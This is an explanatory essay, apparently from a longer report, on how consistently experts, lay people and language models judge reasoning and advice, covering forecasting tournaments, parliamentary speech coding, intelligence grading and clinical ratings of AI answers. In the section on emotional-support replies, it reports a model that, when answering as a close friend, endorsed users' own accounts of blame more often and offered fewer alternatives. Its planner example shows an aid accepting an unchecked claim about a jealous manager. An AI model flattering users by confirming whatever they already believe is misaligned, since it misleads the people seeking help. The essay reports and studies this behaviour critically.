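Karvetski and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o score every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each of 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics from past cases or expressing extreme confidence. They used a statistical model to combine these into one score, weighted to predict accuracy in the first three seasons, and tested it on the fourth. They later applied the method to a separate experiment whose questions resolved in 2025, in which participants rated how helpful rationales were for updating their own forecasts. The table gives each score's correlation with accuracy.

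| Data | People's average rating | Language-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Later experiment, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Later experiment, forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

On single forecasts in the tournament, the model's score reached 0.23 and people's ratings only 0.07. Luck affected both, so it can't fully explain why people's ratings did so badly. But people did slightly better than the model on single forecasts in the later experiment, so 0.07 is not a general figure for human judges. Length was the best single predictor of people's ratings there, with a correlation of 0.53.

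The comparison is also unfair to the human raters. The researchers adjusted the model's scores to predict accuracy but did not do this with the raters' scores. GPT-4o also saw each forecaster's probability, which the raters did not. In the main analysis, the pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the forecast matched the rationale, which the raters could not judge without seeing the forecast. The results therefore don't show that a language model asked for its overall impression would do better than people.

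The language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other much more than the raters did, with a kappa of 0.59 across the 60 patterns. With the scores reduced to whether a pattern was present or absent, kappa was 0.56 and the models agreed 82% of the time.

Those figures describe an easier task, since noticing whether a rationale mentions a past case takes less judgment than deciding how useful it is. If the researchers pooled all 60 patterns to calculate kappa, the models would also raise it by marking common patterns more often than rare ones. GPT-4o found causal reasoning in 77% of rationales but statistical reasoning in only 19%. The scores also depended on the prompt. When GPT-4o scored each pattern separately instead of all 60 at once, only 59.6% of its scores stayed the same.

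### Coding political speeches

Political scientists have a different way of assessing reasoning, which is to record specific things that speakers do. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, introduced the Discourse Quality Index for this purpose. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people in a good debate justify their claims, consider the common good, respect one another and look for agreement. Coders read each speech that makes a demand and assign codes in seven categories. For justification, the codes are:

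- 0 if the speaker gives no reason for the demand
- 1 if the speaker gives a reason but doesn't link it to the demand, or offers only illustrations
- 2 if the speaker gives one complete justification
- 3 if the speaker gives two or more

Two of the index's designers tested it on 56 speeches from a 1998 debate in the British House of Commons about government policy on women. They coded the speeches separately and agreed on 461 of 504 codes, or 91.5%. Kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 in the categories where they could calculate it, and was 0.62 for justification.

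The 91.5% somewhat overstates how well the coders agreed. Three of the nine codes given to each speech never varied; for example, no speaker offered a compromise. Without those three, agreement was 293 out of 336, or 87%. The category with the lowest kappa, respect for counterarguments, also had the fewest relevant speeches. At least one coder thought that ten speeches had a counterargument to deal with, and the two coders agreed on the code for only four of those. Their 89% agreement in this category came mostly from speeches where both thought it didn't apply. This matters for a reflection aid because how the planner handles the case for staying is one of the first things her judges should look at.

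Steenbergen and colleagues also left out things that coders would have struggled to agree on. Habermas considered sincerity essential to good debate, but the index omits it because coders can't observe what a speaker wants. The researchers rejected a finer scale for respect towards social groups, which would have weighed positive statements against negative ones, because they had found that its reliability could be poor. They kept a simpler rule, under which one clearly positive statement about a group earns the top code. Coders can easily agree on whether a speech contains such a statement, but a speech that mostly insults the group can also earn the top code.

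*Conclusion and research outlook* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009) acknowledges this kind of risk, noting that successful reliability tests don't automatically make a measure valid. The instructions in *Appendix* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009) require coders to justify every code in writing, which at least lets others check what a code was based on. Coding this way takes a lot of skilled labour, and in a 2026 trial a language model applied the index instead of human coders.

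### Rating arguments

Researchers who build software to analyse arguments first need people to label examples. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, used theories of argument since Aristotle to define 15 aspects of quality, including clarity, emotional appeal and whether the premises are sufficient for the conclusion. In a pilot, seven of these researchers scored 20 online comments. Agreement among all seven (Krippendorff's alpha) was at most 0.22 on any aspect, even though they had helped write the paper that defined the aspects.

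After the group had discussed the results and refined the guidelines, three annotators scored 320 arguments from debate websites on a scale of 1 to 3. For the two annotators who agreed most on each aspect, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Because only the best-agreeing pair was counted, these figures overstate how well any two people would agree.

Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three annotators gave the same score for 87.5% to 98% of arguments, depending on the aspect. If each annotator had picked 1, 2 or 3 at random, at least two would still have agreed 78% of the time. All three gave the same score for 17% to 45% of arguments.

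Length may have influenced these scores too. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth (2020) reports moderate success in predicting the 15 aspects from the text alone, but warns that a length bias in the data makes the results less valid.

A newer approach is to show judges two arguments and ask which is better. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023), teams had written 279 explanations of their answers to problems such as logic puzzles and estimates. Judges read pairs of explanations for the same problem and chose the one that justified its answer better. Online workers agreed with each other 70.6% of the time, and experts who had taught or researched logic and critical thinking agreed 81.0% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the kappas are about 0.41 and 0.62.

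For comparison, if scores roughly follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores correlate at 0.33 would prefer the same one of two rationales about 61% of the time. Choosing between two rationales probably helps raters agree because differences in how leniently they score no longer matter.

When one of the two answers was more accurate, the online workers chose its explanation 62.2% of the time and the experts 74.4%. This is better evidence of validity than the tournament ratings. But most of the problems came with all the information needed to solve them, so an expert could work out the answer and then choose the explanation that reached it. The planner's judges can't work out the answer first. A comparison also doesn't show whether either argument is good, so a judge could reliably choose the better of two bad reasons for quitting a job.

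### Grading intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies have had official standards for analysis since 2007, following their failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons. The nine "tradecraft standards" include describing how credible sources are, expressing uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically. According to National Intelligence University (2024), one purpose of the standards is to grade a sample of each agency's reports, using a four-point scale for each standard.

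One experiment tested whether different people would give the same grades. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays used a slightly adapted version of the official scale to score 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. They first spent two hours in training, discussing sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. Even so, the ICC was only 0.37 for a single rater. It was 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen.

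Much of the disagreement came from one criterion, the standard on effective visual information. When the researchers left it out, the agreement figure for three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, about as high as six raters reached with it included. The raters complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One felt that it rewarded reports just for having headings, and another pointed out that a report could score very highly without answering the question.

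The official procedure may work better than a single rater. According to *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019), two raters score each report and can discuss it to reach a consensus, and a third then checks the result. However, if the agencies record only the consensus, nobody can tell from their records how often the raters initially disagreed.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) points out that the standards rest on three assumptions: that different people can apply them consistently, that they capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. With basic training, raters in the paper's experiments were at least fairly consistent, and their scores correlated at least moderately with experts' judgments of the same reports. The paper leaves the third assumption for later work. The tournament ratings suggest that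 this assumption may be the weakest of the three, at least when a grade is supposed to show whether a particular judgment is right.

### Why coding schemes reach higher figures

Judges agreed more about justification in the parliamentary speeches (kappa = 0.62) than about the usefulness of forecasters' rationales (kappa = 0.24). One reason is that coders mostly have to notice what a text contains, while raters who give an overall impression also have to decide how much each thing matters.

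Suppose two judges agree completely about what is in the planner's conversation, and both give her a 5 for knowing what she wants and a 1 for checking the facts. If one judge counts values for three-quarters of the overall score and the other counts facts for three-quarters, the first gives her a 4 overall and the second a 2. A coding scheme would record only the 5 and the 1, so the judges would appear to agree perfectly. Whoever later combined the codes into a single score would settle the judges' disagreement about what matters, perhaps without noticing it.

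Written criteria are not enough to produce this effect. The tradecraft scale is very detailed, but many of its criteria contain words such as "properly" and "effective" that each rater has to interpret. A coder using the index for speeches only has to find one positive statement.

Agreement also depends on who the coders are. Two people who designed an index together share many unwritten assumptions about how to use it, so they would probably agree more than two strangers with the same instructions. The raters in the tournament were a much larger and more varied group.

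Overall impressions don't always produce less agreement, though. In the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues, overall quality had the highest alpha of the 15 aspects. The researchers suggest that scoring the other aspects may have guided the annotators' overall judgment. This would fit the finding that physicians agreed more about a patient's competence after judging it under several legal standards. Both results could have other explanations.

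The builders of a reflection aid could therefore ask judges to code specific things in the planner's conversation, such as whether she checked the firm's accounts and whether she considered what might go wrong. Judges would probably agree more about these than about how well she reasoned. But the builders would have to decide how much each code should count. Karvetski and colleagues could choose the weights that best predicted accuracy, because they knew how thousands of forecasts had turned out. The builders have no such record for decisions like the planner's, so they would have to base the weights on somebody's view of what good reasoning is.

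## How far judges agree about advice from AI systems

Judges can also score what the reflection aid writes, rather than what the planner decides. This is easier in one way, because everything they have to judge is in the text. Researchers already collect many such ratings, mostly in medicine, where they can recruit experts trained in the subject of the advice.

### Answers about diabetes

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that explains glucose readings to people who wear a sensor. They built 12 cases, each with a real glucose trace and an invented patient, and chose 12 questions for each case on topics such as food, medication and fear of low blood sugar. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians each answered the questions for two cases, and the AI system, built on GPT-5.1, answered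 all 144. The same clinicians then scored the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Three clinicians rated each answer without being told who had written it, and nobody rated their own.

The AI system's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58. For overall quality (the mean of the six scores), the ICC was 0.272 for a single clinician and 0.529 for the average of three. The single-clinician ICC is almost the same as what Jafari and colleagues found for psychiatrists. For clinical accuracy, where we might expect specialists to agree most, the single-clinician ICC was only 0.087 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.159).

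Most of this agreement came from the difference between the AI system's answers and the clinicians'. Half the answers came from each source, so a lead of 0.782 points creates a variance between answers of (0.782 / 2)², or 0.153. The published standard deviations imply a total variance of about 0.72. The lead would therefore produce an ICC of 0.153 / 0.72, or 0.21, even if the clinicians could not distinguish among the AI answers or among their colleagues' answers. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each quality.

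| Quality | AI system's lead, in points | ICC, one clinician | ICC, average of three | ICC from the lead alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Clarity | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Personalization | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Actionability | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Empathy | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
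| Overall | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The lead accounts for all of the agreement on accuracy, so there is no sign that the clinicians agreed about which AI answers, or which colleagues' answers, were more accurate. Guo and colleagues also calculated the ICC for overall quality separately for each source, and found 0.154 for the AI system's answers and 0.045 for the clinicians', but the difference was not statistically significant.

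The clinicians did not necessarily disagree about the facts of diabetes. About 90% of the ratings for each source raised no safety concern, so there were probably few errors to find. But going by the variances, two clinicians' overall scores for the same answer would typically differ by about 0.8 points, which is as large as the AI system's lead.

The researchers still estimated the lead precisely (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87) because they had 432 ratings for each source. However, their statistical model allowed for some clinicians giving higher ratings overall, but not for some liking the AI system's style more than others did. Because there were only six clinicians, another panel might have produced a noticeably different lead.

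The clinicians could also often tell who had written an answer, and 87.5% of their definite guesses were right. Most of them tended to give higher scores to answers they thought were the AI system's, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared taste for that style of writing. The AI system's answers were also much longer, averaging 211 words compared with 73. Guo and colleagues found no significant relation between length and overall quality after accounting for the source. This is only weak evidence that length didn't matter, because with an ICC of 0.045, a clinician's score for a colleague's answer could hardly correlate above 0.21 (√0.045) with length or any other feature of the answer.

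### A wider range of quality

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) reported much higher figures in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*. Sixteen language models and 60 physicians wrote reports on 60 real outpatient cases, including a diagnosis, a herbal prescription and advice to the patient. Five senior specialists scored nine parts of each report from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written it. The ICC ranged from 0.748 for instructions on taking the medicine to 0.940 for the Western diagnosis.

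Those figures describe the average of five specialists. For a single specialist, they convert to 0.748 / (5 − 4 × 0.748), or 0.37, and 0.940 / (5 − 4 × 0.940), or 0.76. The median of the nine figures is 0.63, still more than twice the 0.27 for a single diabetes clinician.

One likely reason is that some of the reports were very bad. A model called BianCang gave the same diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, including one of kidney disease and one of breast cancer that had spread. Another, HuatuoGPT-2, diagnosed acute hepatitis in 17 cases, including a patient whose periods were late. Specialists with different standards can still agree that such reports are bad. The best models, by contrast, scored more than half a point above the physicians on average.

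If the true quality of the answers in the diabetes study had varied over a similar range (a standard deviation of 0.94 instead of 0.44), and the clinicians had disagreed just as much, the ICC for one clinician would have been 0.63.

The specialists' scores for the physicians' reports alone are a better comparison because they exclude the models. For a single specialist, the ICCs for these reports run from about 0.27 to 0.64, with a median of 0.40. The ICC for prescriptions falls from 0.57 for all reports to 0.29 for the physicians' alone, while the ICC for dosage hardly changes. A narrower range of scores could explain most of these drops, but the specialists may also have disagreed more about physicians' reports. Xie and colleagues don't give the variances needed to rule this out.

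Range can't easily explain why the specialists agreed so much better about physicians' reports (0.40) than the diabetes clinicians did about their colleagues' answers (0.045). The specialists had something close to an answer key, since they scored the reports with reference to the patients' records and the treatment doctors had actually given. The diabetes clinicians had the case materials but no model answer. The physicians in the Chinese study also came from many specialties and levels of seniority, whereas senior specialists wrote all the diabetes answers.

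The reference records also limit what the scores mean. The scores measure how well a report fits the practice of traditional Chinese medicine, and five specialists could agree perfectly about that without knowing whether the herbs help patients. The fit was also incomplete, because the models that outscored the physicians tended to prescribe more ingredients and higher doses than physicians did, and models occasionally prescribed pangolin scales, which come from a protected animal.

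### Desirable or undesirable

Some developers ask experts whether a response is good instead of asking them for a score. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

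The meaning of those percentages depends on the share of responses the clinicians considered desirable, which OpenAI doesn't give. The table shows two possibilities, assuming that any two clinicians use "desirable" equally often.

| Share judged desirable | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Chance that a second clinician confirms an "undesirable" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 to 0.54 | 71% to 77% |
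| 80% | 68% | 0.09 to 0.28 | 28% to 43% |

Agreement is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale in the first case and slight to fair in the second, where another clinician would accept most of the responses that one calls undesirable. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so the first case is more plausible than it would be for ordinary use. But the share of undesirable responses must have differed between models, because the clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The same percentage agreement could therefore mean a lower kappa for the better model.

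The comparison between the models may still be sound. If clinicians' errors are random, they tend to hide a difference between two models rather than create one. A single verdict is much less dependable. If developers trained a reflection aid on one clinician's marks of "good" or "bad", another clinician might have accepted many of the replies marked "bad".

### Thirty questions about each answer

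A more detailed method is to give physicians a list of specific things an answer should contain. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each, such as whether an answer states when to seek emergency care. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, then judged 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 decisions per group to compare.

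Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which they took from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of health answers. Macro-F1 averages the agreement on "met" and the agreement on "not met", each calculated separately, as Kowalska and colleagues recommend. It ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the 11 models, with a mean of 0.772. The groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met, so a macro-F1 of 0.772 implies they agreed on about 77% of decisions. Chance agreement is almost exactly half, which makes kappa about 0.54.

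That is no better than the top of the range for OpenAI's clinicians if half the responses they saw were desirable. Physicians still have to decide how explicit an answer must be, which may explain why breaking it into 30 small questions did not help more. In one case, a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure reported chest tightness and had nearly fainted. The model Claude Opus 4.6 gave a sensible overview, but left points such as the exact threshold for an emergency implicit or general. The two groups differed over whether this met the criteria, and macro-F1 was only 0.253 for this answer, compared with 0.921 for another model's answer to the same case.

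Zheng and colleagues suggest that agreement was lowest for models whose answers left such things implicit. The choice of physicians may also have affected agreement. The second group used more than 20 graders only for the four models with the highest agreement, and between 4 and 12 for each of the other seven. With so few graders, one unusually strict physician can affect a large share of the decisions, so the ranking of models by agreement may partly reflect who graded them.

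Physicians can also agree that an answer leaves something out without agreeing that it should have been included. To set a benchmark, the researchers asked physicians at leading hospitals to write answers to 285 cases, and an independent group judged these against the criteria. On average, the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria. Busy physicians may write briefly and leave out what seems obvious, but many of them might also not have put the missing items on the list. Similarly, judges could agree on whether the planner's aid "mentioned the risk of unemployment" without agreeing on whether a good adviser would have mentioned it to her.

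### An effect smaller than the disagreement

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, tested whether a package of instructions and analysis tools improves AI-written medical research. The researchers work for the company behind the package. They asked six models to plan an analysis of genetic data that might predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts rated the 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which models had used the package.

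Outputs written with the package scored 5.50 on average and those written without it scored 5.11, a difference of 0.39. But the two experts' scores for the same output differed by an average of 0.67 points. The ICC for a single expert was −0.15, which means their scores for the same output were no more alike than their scores for different outputs. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to run a larger study rather than as evidence that the package works.

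They are right to be cautious, though an effect smaller than the disagreement between judges can still be detected with enough outputs. In the diabetes study, two clinicians typically differed by about as much as the AI system's lead, but the lead was still clear because there were so many answers. If the package really adds 0.39 points and outputs vary as much as they did here, a study with about 30 outputs of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More outputs for the same task would not show whether the package helps with other research, or whether the experts were rating the science rather than just how complete the plans looked.

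### Experts and lay judges of everyday advice

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) had 161 online workers judge replies to 50 Reddit posts by people struggling with self-discipline. The workers had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling, personal training and human resources. The researchers call them experts but acknowledge that the term may not technically apply. For each post, the workers compared the most upvoted comment, another popular comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They preferred both AI replies to both human comments.

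No lay panel rated the same replies, but Reddit votes are a rough substitute. The workers gave the most upvoted comments higher average ratings than the less popular ones on every quality, so on average they ranked the human comments the same way as the lay readers who voted.

The wording of the question may have mattered as well as the choice of judge. In a second study, 49 similar workers ranked comments and AI replies that a language model had edited. They put human comments that the model had edited freely first when judging which reply was best overall, but put edited GPT-4o replies first when imagining the person following the advice for several months. With so few raters, the reversal could be due to chance. Length may also have played a part, since free editing had lengthened the human comments from 113 words to 317 on average. Still, the planner's judges might also prefer one reply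 for how it reads today and another for its likely effect on her a year later.

In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), by contrast, participants rated human experts' advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 measures. They found the experts' advice easier to read, better suited to the person's situation and less likely to cause financial harm. The two studies used different topics and writers, so they don't contradict each other. But neither shows whether experts and lay people would give the same advice similar scores.

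In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts, a crowd of online workers and several language models read the same 200 conversations, in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They then answered 21 questions about the support. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, with a range of 0.11 to 0.84. It was 0.77 for how much practical advice the supporter gave, but only 0.29 for whether a response communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. The question about practical advice covered only its amount, so the experts might have agreed much less about whether the advice was good.

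The crowd's agreement with the experts was only weakly related to the experts' agreement with one another. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between expert–expert kappas and expert–crowd kappas was 0.17, compared with 0.67 when a language model replaced the crowd. The low correlation suggests that lay people were not just noisier experts, who should have come closest to the experts on the questions where the experts agreed most.

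The model's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' 0.58 with each other. However, the researchers compared the model with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's. A fourth expert compared in the same way might also have scored above 0.58, so the result doesn't show that the model judges better than an expert.

The small study by Yao and colleagues also had non-expert reviewers, who were familiar with biomedicine but not specialists in the task. A single non-expert's rating of quality had an ICC of 0.11. For one model, Kimi K2.6, the package raised the non-experts' ratings by 1.68 points but did not change the experts' ratings. The researchers suggest that the package may have made the outputs better organised without fixing the weaknesses that experts noticed. This result only illustrates what might happen, because it comes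 from one output without the package and two with it.

The evidence of such a gap is stronger in emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, answering each post as itself, as a close friend and as a therapist. The researchers distinguished between soothing people, offering them another way to see the situation, and endorsing their own account of who or what was to blame. Both roles made the replies more soothing. But as a friend, the model endorsed people's accounts more often and offered fewer alternatives, while as a therapist it did the reverse.

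When two clinically trained raters both found the endorsement, a majority of the lay raters noticed it only 60% of the time. These were probably the clearer cases, since both trained raters had to agree. When the endorsement was absent, the lay majority was right 86% of the time. Two language models used as judges agreed substantially with the trained raters. The lay raters found the different roles about equally helpful and desirable.

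Suppose the planner writes that her manager rejects her designs out of jealousy, and the aid replies that it must be exhausting to work for someone who feels threatened by her. A lay judge may see only sympathy, while a clinician may notice that the aid has accepted an explanation it couldn't check. The explanation could be true, so accepting it isn't always a mistake. But if the builders used lay ratings of helpfulness to choose between a friendly aid and a more questioning one, the two might score the same, even if one regularly confirmed whatever people already believed about their jobs.

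## Telling judges' errors from differences in their values

A lay judge has probably made a mistake if they overlook that an aid has accepted the planner's account of her manager. A judge who gives the planner's decision a 2 because she is leaving a secure job may not be mistaken, even if another judge gives it a 5. A mistake and a disagreement about how much security matters can produce the same gap between scores, but more careful judging could remove only the mistake.

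### Leniency, pattern difference and occasion error

*Noise* (Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, 2021) splits disagreement among judges into three parts. Level noise is differences in leniency between judges. Stable pattern noise is their stable disagreements about particular items. Occasion noise is variation in the scores one judge gives the same item on different occasions, perhaps because of tiredness or a better mood.

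Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo score four decisions from 1 to 5, then score them again two months later without seeing their earlier scores. Each cell gives both scores.

| Judge | Planner joins her friend's firm | Man puts all his savings into one share | Nurse goes part-time to study | Accountant refuses a promotion to see more of his children | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
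| Ben | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| Cleo | 5, 4 | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On average, Ada scores a point below the overall average of 3 and Cleo a point above it, which is a difference in leniency. The accountant's decision averages 3, so we would expect Cleo to give it a 4. She gives it a 5 both times, and the extra point is a pattern difference. Ben gives the same decision a 1 and later a 3, which is occasion error.

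Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, measures each part as a variance. The averages used to estimate one part also include some of the others, so the calculation subtracts that portion.

| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion error | Half the squared gap between a judge's two scores, averaged over the 12 pairs: 5 / 12 | 0.42 | 15% |
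| Pattern difference | Squared gaps between each judge's average for a decision and the expected score, added up and divided by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1): 5 / 6, or 0.83. Then subtract half the occasion error | 0.63 | 23% |
| Leniency | Variance of the judges' averages (1.00), minus 0.83 / 4 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Real differences between decisions | Variance of the decisions' averages (1.17), minus 0.83 / 3 | 0.89 | 33% |

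The ICC for a single judge is therefore 0.33. If each judge had scored different decisions, though, nobody could tell whether Ada was strict or had been given worse decisions. Having every judge score every decision once solves that problem but leaves pattern differences mixed with occasion error. Judging by the first round alone, for example, Ben seems to object strongly to the accountant's choice. To separate pattern differences from occasion error, judges have to score at least some decisions twice.

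A shortcut is to compare how well judges' scores correlate with their own earlier scores and with other people's. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* did this with ratings of photographs. Ratings of how dominant a face looked had an average correlation of 0.62 with the same person's earlier ratings and 0.37 with someone else's. About 37% of the variation in a typical person's ratings was therefore shared with others, another 25% was stable but personal, and the remaining 38% was error that varied between occasions. When people rated gender instead, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, leaving only 8% for personal differences.

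People might look consistent because they remember their first rating. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* estimated that memory contributed little to repeated ratings of images. But a judge who has read an hour of the planner's conversation and thought hard about a score is more likely to remember that score, so a gap of weeks or months between ratings seems wise.

Kahneman and his co-authors define noise as unwanted variability, and they accept that variety is welcome in matters of taste, such as film reviews. They tentatively suggest that stable pattern noise is typically the largest of the three parts of noise and that occasion noise is often small. Sibony told *McKinsey Quarterly* that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance and the rest is noise.

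For the planner's judges, though, it isn't obvious which parts of the disagreement are unwanted. Occasion error usually is, but Cleo's pattern difference may come from a considered view about family life or from a grudge against her own employer. Her leniency is ambiguous too. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that a high average can reflect either a real opinion or a habit of using the top of the scale.

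### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues argue that their three psychiatrists disagreed on principle rather than by mistake. The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. For each of the eight qualities, the table gives each psychiatrist's average score and the ICC for a single psychiatrist, which ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Higher scores are always better, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm.

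| Quality | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
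| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these replies differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. For scale, scores of 4, 4 and 5 give an average difference of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but modest, and the researchers compared the extremes of a list of ten risks.

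In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply may drive a person away permanently. C stressed that a reply that suits one cultural community may be wrong for another, and that an AI system has almost no information about the user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement.

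#### Was the disagreement principled?

The best evidence for their conclusion is that C gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries, citing the lack of an explicit AI disclaimer. But this is mostly a difference in leniency, and the rubric may have caused it. Its description of a 2 begins "No disclaimer" and adds that the reply oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted.

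A reply that sends the user to a doctor but never mentions being an AI doesn't fully match the rubric's description of a 2 or a 4. C could have given it a 2 because the disclaimer was missing, and A could have given it a 4 because it included a referral. They may have chosen differently because of their views about AI in mental health, as the researchers believe, or because either score meant ignoring half of its description. If the rubric had scored disclaimers and referrals separately, C and A might have agreed on both.

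Under the paper's own rubric, C's high harm scores mean that C saw the least harm. Yet the paper also argues that C's scores fit together because C saw the most potential for harm and the least empathy. C may have found the replies harmless but inadequate, which is a coherent view but not the one the paper describes. B's scores don't clearly match B's stated priorities either. Their scores for empathy and for boundaries correlated at 0.90, which looks more like one general impression than a special concern with empathy.

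Each outlook is represented by only one of the three psychiatrists, so we can't tell whether their scores reflect a school of thought or an individual habit. The case for schools of thought would be much stronger if ten psychiatrists with C's outlook had scored the replies like C, and ten with A's outlook had scored them like A. The psychiatrists had also practised together for only one 90-minute session, which may not have included a reply that exposed the gap in the rubric. Jafari and colleagues reply that much longer discussion might produce conformity rather than independent judgments, which is a fair worry but doesn't show that the psychiatrists had understood the scale in the same way.

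The interviews are also weak evidence of what the psychiatrists were thinking as they scored. They took place after all the scoring and included questions about why the ratings differed, and the researchers searched the transcripts for explanations of patterns they had already found.

Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was occasion error. Real differences between replies accounted for about 27% of the variation. If the psychiatrists had scored the replies again and the ICC between their own two sets of scores had been 0.95, then 5% of the variation would be occasion error and 68% would be stable differences between psychiatrists. If the ICC had been 0.50, those shares would be 50% and 23%. Rescoring would show little about C's scores for boundaries, because C gave nearly everything a 2 and would look consistent anyway. It would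 be much more useful for replies about suicide, where the scores varied more and matter most.

### What the HealthBench records can and can't separate

OpenAI's HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an AI reply met a particular criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. Differences in leniency were therefore a minor source of disagreement, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced overall disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

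Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to pattern differences and occasion error. That seems too high, because their model has no separate term for the reply, so the figure also includes real differences in quality. The physicians' rate of disagreement allows a rough correction. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians judging unrelated replies would disagree about 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of the time. Physicians judging the same reply on the same criterion disagreed 22.5% of the time, which implies that about 36% of the variation is common to them. Subtracting the criterion's 16% leaves about 20% for real differences between replies. Pattern differences and occasion error together then account for roughly 60%.

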